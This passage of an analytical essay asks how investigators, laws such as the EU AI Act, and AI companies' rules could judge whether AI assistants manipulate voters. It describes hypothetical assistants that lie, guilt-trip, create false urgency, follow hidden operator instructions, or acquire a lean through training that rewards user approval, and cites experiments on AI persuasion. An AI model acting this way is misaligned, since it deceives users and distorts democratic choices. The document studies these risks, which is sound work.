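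A 4-point shift is also small for such an expensive method. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 4² ≈ 613

The values 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 4-point difference. Two deliberating groups would need over 1,200 people, whereas a national Deliberative Poll in Mongolia in 2017 had nearly 700. Adjusting for people's first answers would lower that number, but the influence of group members on one another would raise it. She would need four times as many people to detect a remaining gap of 2 points. Online discussions would be cheaper. In Fishkin's early online polls, small groups met by voice for about an hour a week.

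### Views that people bring with them

In *Populism and democracy* (2019), Assef Sharon doubts that discussion can be relied on to correct manipulation, arguing that open public discussion is itself prone to manipulation and deception, even when the public is competent. Noggle explains that manipulation may already have warped the opinions and values people bring to the discussion, and that the discussion may give manipulators another opportunity.

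Organisers can limit manipulation during the discussion because they choose the materials and the experts. Influence from before the discussion is harder to deal with. Balanced materials can correct a false figure, but suppose months of conversation with an assistant have made a voter care more about her tax bill and less about her village clinic. She could read both sides' evidence carefully and still weigh it by the priorities the assistant gave her. Her support would last through the weekend, and only the comparison with non-users would make an investigator suspicious.

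Some philosophers are more hopeful. Noggle suggests that people might see through earlier manipulation under Dowding's conditions, which require them to seek the truth and not just to win. David Estlund and Hélène Landemore hold that deliberation separates good arguments and information from bad. The philosopher Etienne Brown replies that misinformation still makes democracies less able to reach sound decisions.

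Fishkin's polls provide some evidence for the hopeful side. People who became better informed were more likely to change their policy views, while education and economic advantage didn't predict change. This suggests that participants were learning and not just deferring to their more privileged neighbours, although it is only a correlation. The evidence is also about what people know, and a quiz that tests knowledge can't show whether a voter's priorities have recovered.

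The comparison with non-users will also become less useful as more people use assistants. Non-users hear the assistant's arguments from their friends, and would hear them again if they deliberated with users, so the investigator should have the two groups deliberate separately. But she could do little if nearly everyone had used similar assistants for years. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith worried that advertising as a whole draws people towards private consumption and away from public goods, even if no single advertisement does. If assistants had a similar combined effect, there might be no unaffected people left for comparison.

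### Is there a public will to distort?

Fishkin's definition seems to assume that manipulation distorts something that was already there. The economist Joseph Schumpeter denied this, because he thought that parties and interest groups manufacture the will of the people much as advertisers manufacture demand, so that it is "the product and not the motive power of the political process". Disch's mobilisation conception of representation is less cynical but raises the same difficulty. On her view, people form their political preferences partly in response to those who claim to represent them, so the public has no prior will for politicians to respond to. An assistant that mobilises support for a measure might then be doing what parties and campaigners have always done.

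Polls suggest that many opinions are very thin. In a study by George Bishop and colleagues, many Americans gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which didn't exist. Twenty years later, the *Washington Post* asked about repealing it, telling half of the sample that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and the other half that the Republican Congress did. Fishkin interprets the answers as reactions to these cues. It would be strange to accuse an assistant of distorting what such people wanted.

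Even firm individual preferences may not add up to a public will. Suppose there are three options for a district's health budget, and a third of voters rank them in each of these orders:

- new hospital, village clinics, tax cut
- village clinics, tax cut, new hospital
- tax cut, new hospital, village clinics

Two-thirds prefer the hospital to the clinics, two-thirds the clinics to the tax cut, and two-thirds the tax cut to the hospital. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the winner. The political scientist William Riker argued that a chair who does this isn't overriding the group's will, because the group has no single preference. A yes-or-no referendum avoids this problem during the vote itself, but someone has already chosen which measure to put on the ballot.

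Fishkin can answer part of this objection. The standard is what people *would* think under good conditions, so it doesn't require them to have had a view beforehand. But if deliberation also creates preferences, someone has to explain why those preferences should have more authority than the ones an assistant creates. Fishkin compares deliberative opinion to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. On this view, we should take the conclusions of both seriously because the conditions were fair, even though neither describes what people actually think.

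Repeating a deliberation can test whether it produces a stable answer. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Deliberative Polls in different parts of Texas asked how the state should supply electricity, and all eight reached broadly similar conclusions. On average, the share of participants willing to pay at least a dollar more a month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Suppose an investigator repeated a deliberation on the ballot measure ten times. If support always ended up between 47 and 49 percent, she could reasonably say that an assistant that moved support to 52 percent had pushed people past their considered view. If support ranged from 35 to 65 percent, there would be no considered view precise enough for judging a 4-point shift.

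Disch would instead judge representation by what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly how well a political system brings out objections from the people it represents. An investigator using that standard would ask whether voters could discover the assistant's lean and contest it. The investigator wouldn't need to know what voters had wanted beforehand.

### The earlier self or the later self

A similar difficulty arises within a single person. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose the assistant caused the change. Its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries worked better than encouraging her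 to eat well. Alice ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her before, and she approves of influence she would once have called manipulative.

Deliberation adds another possible judge, the Alice who has talked to a doctor and thought it over, but she is only one more version of Alice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could be in. Adding another state can't remove that ambiguity, so we still need an argument for letting the reflective Alice decide. The obvious argument is that she knows more than the other Alices and has heard the case for each of their views.

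It also matters whether Alice reflects as she was when she asked for help or as she is now that she has stopped worrying, because she may now dismiss figures that would have alarmed her earlier. If she would reach the same view from both starting points after talking to the doctor, we don't have to choose between them. If she wouldn't, reflection hasn't settled the matter, as with the electorate in the unresolved pattern.

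Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### When AI helps to run the deliberation

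AI may also influence the deliberation itself. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* reports that some of Fishkin's discussions use AI-assisted moderation, which manages the queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds. Fishkin says this leads to very equal participation. Timing speakers gives an AI system little opportunity to favour a side, but it would have much more if it summarised the discussion, chose which questions reached the experts or drafted the briefing materials.

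Suppose the assistant and the moderator run on the same model, which leans towards the measure. The assistant moves its users from 48 to 52 before the weekend, and during the weekend the moderator moves non-users to 52 as well. The investigator would see the endorsed pattern and clear the assistant, even though she had measured the same lean twice. To check for this, she could assign human moderators to a randomly chosen half of the groups and see whether those groups reached different conclusions. She should also ask participants whether they consulted their own assistants in the evenings, since many people would probably ask a chatbot to explain the briefing materials.

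### Asking people what counts as manipulation

Deliberative polling doesn't show whether voters accept how the assistant changed their minds. The simplest way to find out is to show them what it did and ask whether they consider it manipulation. In 2024, Klenk knew of only one group of studies, by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, that explicitly addressed ordinary ideas of manipulation. They found that people's judgments of the impact and seriousness of manipulation depend on the context. So we can't assume that voters would accept from an assistant what they accept from a shop.

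Klenk also warns that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. Before asking voters whether they accept the influence, an investigator should therefore tell them what they couldn't have noticed, such as an operator's secret instruction or the facts the assistant left out.

People may also judge the cause instead of the tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. In a referendum, someone who thinks voting against the measure would be seriously immoral may therefore see nothing manipulative in a guilt trip that favours it. The investigator could write a version of the guilt trip for each side and randomly assign each person to read one. If supporters of the measure call it manipulation only when it favours the other side, their answers reflect their politics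 more than the tactic.

Skwire suspects that Akerlof and Shiller blame manipulation for choices that look irrational to them, and the organisers of a deliberation can make the same mistake. Suppose voters study the evidence for a weekend and still support a measure that the organisers consider foolish. The organisers may decide that the conditions weren't good enough, or that the manipulation must have affected voters very deeply. Sharon's objection makes this mistake more tempting, because anyone can explain away a result they dislike by claiming hidden damage to voters' values. To guard against this mistake, both campaigns could approve the conditions in advance, and organisers could agree not to infer manipulation from the voters' conclusion alone.

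Klenk raises a more troubling possibility, that an AI system might change people's views of what counts as manipulation until they regard hidden influence and attempts to induce mistakes as legitimate persuasion. Klenk thinks designers shouldn't then simply revise their theory to match. An investigator could look for such a change by showing the same ten conversations to randomly chosen users and non-users of an assistant. If non-users call six of them manipulative on average and users only four, the assistant has probably made its users more tolerant. She could also keep using standards that people set before they had assistants. But people can have good reasons to revise their ideas about manipulation, as they do with other moral ideas, and fixed standards would prevent that.

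### What would happen to the 4 points

Fishkin's test partly avoids the circularity of judging AI by what voters want when AI can change what they want. An assistant can't pass just by making voters like the measure, because their support also has to survive discussion with people who know the other side's case. It could still pass when it shouldn't if it had already influenced everyone available for comparison, or if AI had shaped the materials or the standards. These conditions are harder to bring about than a change in the polls, and an investigator can check for some of them.

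Version A should do well. If its evidence is accurate and balanced, the briefing materials will contain much the same evidence, and non-users who deliberate should move towards 52 too.

Version B does badly if the facts it omits are important. Fishkin's example is a campaign for "clean coal", which truthfully claims that clean coal is cleaner than dirty coal. But the campaign promotes tax incentives that would let clean coal replace natural gas and renewables, which are cleaner still. In some Deliberative Polls, coal's advocates had to share a stage with advocates of other fuels. If version B's users return to 48 once they hear the other side, we should discount the 4 points, even if B openly said that it was presenting one side. On several other accounts, that disclosure would mean B wasn't manipulative.

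With versions C and D, the result depends on whether informed voters support the measure. If they oppose it, deliberation should undo the effects of the lies, the guilt and the false urgency. If they support it, users may keep their new opinion for better reasons, and the assistant will pass even though it lied to or frightened them. The same assistant could therefore pass in one referendum and fail in the next without changing its behaviour. This makes deliberative polling a better test of whether to count the 4 points than of whether the assistant behaved acceptably.

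Version E's users would probably still find its accurate arguments convincing after deliberation, so they might accept the change. But they might object to the operator's secret instruction when they learned of it, and only the direct question about the assistant's methods would reveal that objection.

Version F doesn't meet Fishkin's definition, because nobody intended to change anyone's views. If the intent requirement is dropped, F is a good candidate for the test, because the investigator doesn't need to inspect its training. If F changed voters' views by explaining the evidence well, non-users should reach a similar view when they see the same evidence. If F changed voters' views by flattering them, their support should fall when they have to defend it to a neighbour who disagrees.

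## The criteria used in law and in AI companies' rules

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules against manipulation while philosophers still disagree about what it is. The most detailed rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It combines several of the philosophers' criteria but also requires significant harm, and it isn't clear that a changed vote counts as such harm.

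### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), four conditions must all hold before Article 5(1)(a) applies:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
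4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for that reason, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

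The European Commission counts as "subliminal" any technique that can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions and opinions. This covers more than images that flash by too fast to see. One of the Commission's examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The definition is close to Ware's condition that people don't know about or understand the influence, and it is just as broad. Even version A, the assistant that gives balanced evidence, might meet this part of the definition, in which case the other conditions would be needed to exclude it.

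Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit biases or other weaknesses. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so being obvious does not exempt version D's guilt trips.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human needs to have intended the manipulation. The European Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them well during training. That could describe version F, whose training rewarded replies that users liked. However, "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and limit it where significant harm is reasonably likely. A developer who looked for the lean and tried to reduce it would therefore have a better defence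 than one who never checked. This resembles Baron's view that people can manipulate through recklessness.

Deceptive techniques, which include version C's deliberate lies, present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The European Commission would generally excuse a chatbot that invents facts by accident if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. It would not do so if the provider intends the chatbot for a sensitive setting, such as health, education or elections, or if someone deploys it in one. It might therefore excuse a general-purpose assistant that relied on an out-of-date budget, but not a campaign's own chatbot that made the same mistake.

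Version B contains no false statements, but the ban may still cover it. The Commission suggests using EU consumer law to help interpret the ban, and under that law accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

### A different decision

Like Goodin's test, the third condition compares what people decided with what they would have decided without the influence. A 4-point rise in average support doesn't show how many decisions changed. Suppose users' ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and everyone above 50 votes yes. If every rating rises by 4 points, moving the average from 48 to 52, the yes vote rises from about 47 to about 53 percent. Roughly six users in a hundred then vote differently than they would have otherwise.

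An authority wouldn't have to find those six, because under the European Commission's interpretation it is usually enough that the technique is likely to impair the decision of an "average" individual in the targeted group. The idea comes from consumer law, where it means a reasonably well-informed and observant person, not a statistical average. If the system tailors its messages so closely that the average person isn't a useful guide, the authority can look at the effect on particular people instead. That would help with an assistant that deceives only one user in ten.

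The Commission sets a high standard for an informed decision, under which people should know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour. Version E's users plausibly don't meet this standard, because they don't know that an operator ordered the assistant to promote the measure. But the same is plausibly true of most people who use any chatbot, and an authority would also have to show that the assistant's technique had made Version E's users decide appreciably worse.

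The condition concerns behaviour, which matters because an AI system can change the very wishes by which it is judged. During the drafting debate, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warned in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a system could distort people's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later. They wanted the ban to mention preferences explicitly. The final text refers only to behaviour and decisions, although the Commission counts damage to the way people form opinions as part of an impaired decision. An assistant that improved its approval ratings by changing what people wanted, without leading anyone to act differently, might escape the ban.

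Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. The version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 also covered known or predicted personality traits, but the final version doesn't. An assistant that dwelt on danger because it had worked out that a user was anxious would therefore break this rule only if her anxiety amounted to a disability. Exploiting her loneliness wouldn't break it either, because the European Commission excludes loneliness on the grounds that anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply in both cases.

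### Is a changed vote a significant harm?

The European Commission lists four main types of harm: physical, psychological, financial and economic. Wider harm to society can add to these. A vote for the wrong side of a referendum doesn't clearly fit any of the four. EPD's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), from a European network of democracy organisations, argues that it is legally very difficult to prove significant harm in an election, to measure it, or to show how likely an AI system is to cause it. The guidelines published the following year offered little help. EPD's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises them for having no concrete examples about elections.

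There is a reasonable case for counting a changed vote as significant harm. Protecting democracy is one of the Act's stated aims, and the ban covers harm to groups. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. A referendum result affects everyone and may last for decades.

But it is hard to say what the harm would be. It could include any bad effect of the measure once it passes, such as the money a tax on second homes costs their owners. Almost every measure leaves somebody worse off, so an authority would have to decide whether this one was bad on balance, which is what the two campaigns were arguing about. Under this definition, a lie that won support for a good measure would also not count as harmful.

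Another answer is that the distorted vote is itself the harm, whichever way it went. That avoids taking sides, but the third condition already requires a distorted decision. If every distorted decision were a significant harm, the fourth condition would add nothing, and lawmakers are unlikely to have included it for no reason.

An authority would have a stronger case against an assistant that stopped people from voting by giving them a false registration deadline. They would have lost something valuable however they had meant to vote, and investigators could count how many people were affected. The authority would still need to persuade a court that the harm didn't have to be physical, psychological or economic.

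The harm requirement has a sensible purpose. Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Manipulation*, argues that the law should restrict AI manipulation when it has a negative impact, because people sometimes accept such influence to get a result they want, such as better health. This works well for a fitness app, whose users mostly agree about what they want from it, but less well for a referendum, where voters disagree about which result is good.

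In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's researchers used a lower threshold of harm for their experiment because they couldn't ethically cause participants serious harm, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. In the referendum example, each of the six people in a hundred who vote differently may lose little, but together they reverse the result.

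### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but didn't change the rules on manipulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December.

The new bans show another way to write such a rule. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider can break them even if its system has a different purpose, provided the prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. No proof of significant harm is required. A similar rule on manipulation could apply to an assistant that repeatedly invented deadlines in conversations about a referendum, if its developer had done little to stop it. Testers could check this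 without knowing how anyone voted. Such a rule would be harder to apply, because people can usually recognise a sexual image, whereas experts in Google DeepMind's study barely agreed on borderline manipulative replies.

Who enforces the ban depends on who built the system. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the assistant and the underlying model, or when the assistant is part of a very large online platform. National authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office would handle version F if it came straight from a model developer, while a national authority would handle version E if a local company built it on someone else's model. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a lot for version E because most people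 who know about the secret instruction work for the operator.

### Rules for powerful models and for elections

Other EU rules don't require proof that a particular voter suffered harm. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine these providers.

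The Code, which dates from July 2025, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so it is closer to what Franklin, Tomei and Gorman wanted. It is also about what a model could do if someone misused it. A developer might run experiments like Google DeepMind's before releasing a model, find that it was dangerously persuasive and add safeguards. The safeguards could make versions C, D and E less likely, but the experiments wouldn't show whether a particular assistant had manipulated voters after its release.

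The AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk if their provider intends them to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The definition doesn't require manipulation, so an entirely honest campaign chatbot would count as high-risk. High-risk systems are allowed, but they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk. The rules take effect in December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address which systems this covers. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft includes chatbots that political actors use to win support and tools that match voters to parties. It excludes a general-purpose chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice or gives only neutral facts about an election. A general-purpose chatbot without such a safeguard may count as a voting-advice tool,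 though EPD thinks the draft should be clearer about this. The chatbots in the Hungarian tests might therefore be high-risk, even if their errors weren't manipulation.

Version F would probably not be high-risk if it never gave voting advice. Under the draft, a high-risk system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". Version E is more likely to be high-risk, since its operator has turned a general assistant into a tool for winning a referendum.

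In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving any voting advice, Erikson reports. Investigators have to prove only that a chatbot recommended a candidate, not that there was manipulation, intent or harm. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because chatbots can help people who know little about politics and wouldn't read a party's programme. The ban would also miss an assistant that never told anyone how to vote but steadily presented one side's facts.

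### Disclosure instead of prohibition

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated systems. Compliance is easy to check, but each of the six assistants would satisfy the rule as long as its users knew it was an AI. A similar notice had no detectable effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

According to the European Commission's summary, the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying them as political and an explanation of how they were targeted, including any use of AI. Online advertisers may target people only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

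These disclosures are closer to the fuller notice that halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If version E's remarks count as political advertising, its operator would have to label them, and the secrecy that makes E objectionable would largely disappear. The regulation would not cover version F, because nobody is using it to advertise. Major platforms responded to the regulation by refusing all political advertisements in the EU, according to Erikson, so it has had the unwelcome side effect of reducing open campaigning as well as the hidden kind.

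In the United States, the First Amendment makes it difficult to ban political persuasion, even when it is misleading. California's bot law, in force since 2019, instead prohibits using a bot to influence someone's vote while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message. An operator who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability, however one-sided the bot's arguments are.

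California later tried to go further with a law against materially deceptive election content. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked nearly all of it on free-speech grounds, and at that stage left in place only a disclosure requirement for audio recordings. Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a government that could ban misleading political arguments would have to decide which arguments were misleading, and its own members would often be candidates. But requiring speakers to disclose their identity doesn't stop them from citing false figures or guilt-tripping voters.

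### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies can set stricter rules than a government could, because they decide how their own products behave. Three have published documents that deal with manipulation, and each takes a different approach.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, say that a model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. This is close to Noggle's 1996 theory, in which people can manipulate others by directing their attention away from what matters. The document permits general political persuasion, such as a campaign speech, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views.

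Testers could check the second rule by asking for a speech in favour of the measure, and then for a message designed to frighten anxious pensioners into supporting it. The model should write the first and refuse the second. For the rule on steering, they could ask it neutral questions about the measure and count the facts it leaves out on each side. The phrase "an agenda of its own" may not cover version E, where the agenda belongs to the operator. The Model Spec also tells models not to mislead users, which may cover an assistant that hides why it brought up a referendum.

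Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would permit a fair warning about a hospital closure. The document adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

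Operators can change some of these defaults, but they may not have Claude manipulate users against their interests through methods such as false urgency. This prohibition covers most of version D. But the words "against their interests" could cause the same difficulty as Barnhill's definition, because it is often unclear what a voter's interests are in a referendum.

The remark about comfort turns the concealed-intent account into a check the model can run on itself. This might work for version E, where the assistant has access to the secret instruction. It would fail for version F if the assistant had not detected its own lean to one side, since it would then have no reason for discomfort. Outsiders would do better to use the disclosure test.

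Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025 it has included a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The company's researchers define manipulation by its process, but the threshold depends mainly on how much a model can influence people and how bad the results could be. It isn't a rule about political balance, so an assistant could favour one side in every answer and stay well below it.

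All three documents state what a company intends, but a model may not behave that way. For example, chatbots sometimes decline to give voting advice and then give it. Erikson proposes independent audits of the advice, the policies behind it and the safeguards. An audit of the policies alone would miss cases where a model doesn't follow them.

### Which assistants the rules would catch

None of these rules would catch version A unless it started recommending how to vote. The table gives the likeliest verdicts on the others.

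| Rule | Criterion | Evidence needed | Versions it would catch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Hidden, manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts a decision and causes significant harm | The technique, its likely effect on decisions, and the harm | C, D and E, perhaps B and F, but only if a changed vote is a significant harm | Changes in opinion that don't affect behaviour |
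| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | The vulnerability, its exploitation, and the harm | D, if it exploits such a group and causes significant harm | Personality, grief and loneliness |
| AI Act, chatbot disclosure | Hiding that the user is talking to an AI | The notice users see | None, if users know it is an AI | Aims, falsehoods and pressure |
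| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Intention to influence a vote | The system's intended purpose and safeguards | E, and B, C or D if someone built them to win votes; regulated, not banned | Unintended leans such as F's |
| Code of Practice | Capacity to distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Experiments and risk assessments | None directly | What a particular assistant did |
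| EU political advertising regulation | Undisclosed advertising, or targeting without consent | Sponsorship and targeting records | E, and B if it is unlabelled advertising | Persuasion that isn't advertising |
| Brazil's ban | Giving voting advice | The chatbot's replies | Any version that recommends a vote | One-sided information without a recommendation |
| California's bot law | Intent to mislead people about a bot's identity and message | The operator's intent and the missing disclosure | None, if users know it is a bot | Manipulation by a bot that identifies itself |
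| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users, or exploiting a group's characteristics | Test conversations | B, C, D and F; E less certainly | Agendas that belong to an operator |
| Anthropic's constitution | Bypassing reason, exploiting weaknesses, unfitting emotion or influence the model would hide | Test conversations and operators' instructions | C, D and E; B and F if they should be balanced | Leans the model doesn't know it has |
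| Google DeepMind's framework | Capacity to change people substantially, with severe harm | Experiments with people | None directly | Small or unintended leans |

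## From a shift in opinion to a judgment on a particular system

To penalise one of the six assistants, an authority would have to trace a change in public opinion to that assistant, and then to a person or company. This would require four separate findings.

| Finding | Evidence for it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shifted | Repeated surveys of the same people | Mistaking a change in who answers for a change of mind |
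| The assistant caused the shift | A comparison with people whom researchers randomly left without it | Comparing users with non-users who differed from the start |
| Part of the shift came about illegitimately | A comparison with the same assistant minus the suspect feature | Calling the whole shift manipulation |
| Someone is answerable for that part | Records of what each company knew and could have changed | Blaming whoever's name is on the product |

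In the referendum example, the 4-point gap comes from comparing users with similar people who didn't use the assistant. But people who use an AI assistant may be more open to new policies than non-users of the same age, income and party. To rule this out, an investigator could offer the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a panel. If only 60 percent of that half opened it, and it moved them by 4 points on average, the two halves would differ by 2.4 points, and the investigator would have to divide by 0.6 to recover the effect on users.

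Experiments often establish the second finding without the third. For instance, the people who changed their minds in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* may have been responding to honest arguments rather than manipulative cues.

### From the laboratory to an election

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Much of its case rests on evidence that older kinds of campaigning achieve little. In 2017, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects.

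Simon and Altay think the main bottleneck is attention. A message can't persuade someone who never sees it, and voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. Chatbot experiments avoid this problem by paying people to have the conversation.

Their argument doesn't depend on AI being a poor persuader, and later evidence shows that AI persuades very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated one of ten British policies on a 0–100 scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows each group's effect relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

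| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 12.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

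The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. In the other experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

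A rough formula shows what such results could mean for an election:

shift in the electorate = share of voters reached × shift in each voter reached × share of that shift left on polling day

The firm in CBS News' report sent over 3 million campaign texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. If every text went to a different voter, about 1.2 percent of them had a conversation. Even if each conversation moved a voter by 12.9 points and the effect did not fade, average support among everyone texted would rise by 0.15 points.

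An assistant that people already use every day could reach far more voters. If 40 percent of the electorate discussed the measure with it in the final week and moved by 12.9 points each, average support would rise by about 5 points. If they had the same conversations in spring and kept only 1.9 points, average support would rise by less than 1 point.

AI systems probably reach more voters now than when Simon and Altay wrote. They cite a survey in which 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news, whereas two in five Americans said before the 2026 midterms that they had used AI tools to look for election information. The questions differ, though, and someone looking for election information may want a polling station rather than a discussion of how to vote. The 1-point effect in the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggests that even a persuasive system may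 get few chances to persuade.

AI doesn't yet have an overwhelming cost advantage either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, uses simulations to estimate that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot. Traditional methods cost about $100.

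Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks getting people's attention and changing their views for long are harder. The 2026 midterms are consistent with this view but don't prove it. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), campaigns and other groups spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

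Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, may go too far in concluding that persuasion in studies hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world. Most of the $187 million went on videos, which can't answer a voter's objections, and some of the losing candidates might have lost by more without them. A 1-point effect would also be very hard to see in an election that one party won easily. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* add that some attempts at influence may not have come to light. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed a national result, but small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

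To judge an assistant in a real campaign, an investigator therefore has to measure its effect on its usual users over the period that matters. She can't assume that effect will match one found in a laboratory.

### How much of the shift depends on false claims

Suppose she recruits a panel before the campaign and randomly divides it into three groups of 2,000. The first group uses the assistant as it is, the second uses a copy with the false claims removed, and the third has no assistant. By polling day, support is 4.0 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 2.6 points higher in the second than in the third. So 1.4 of the 4.0 points, or 35 percent, seem to depend on the false claims.

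If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the first two groups is

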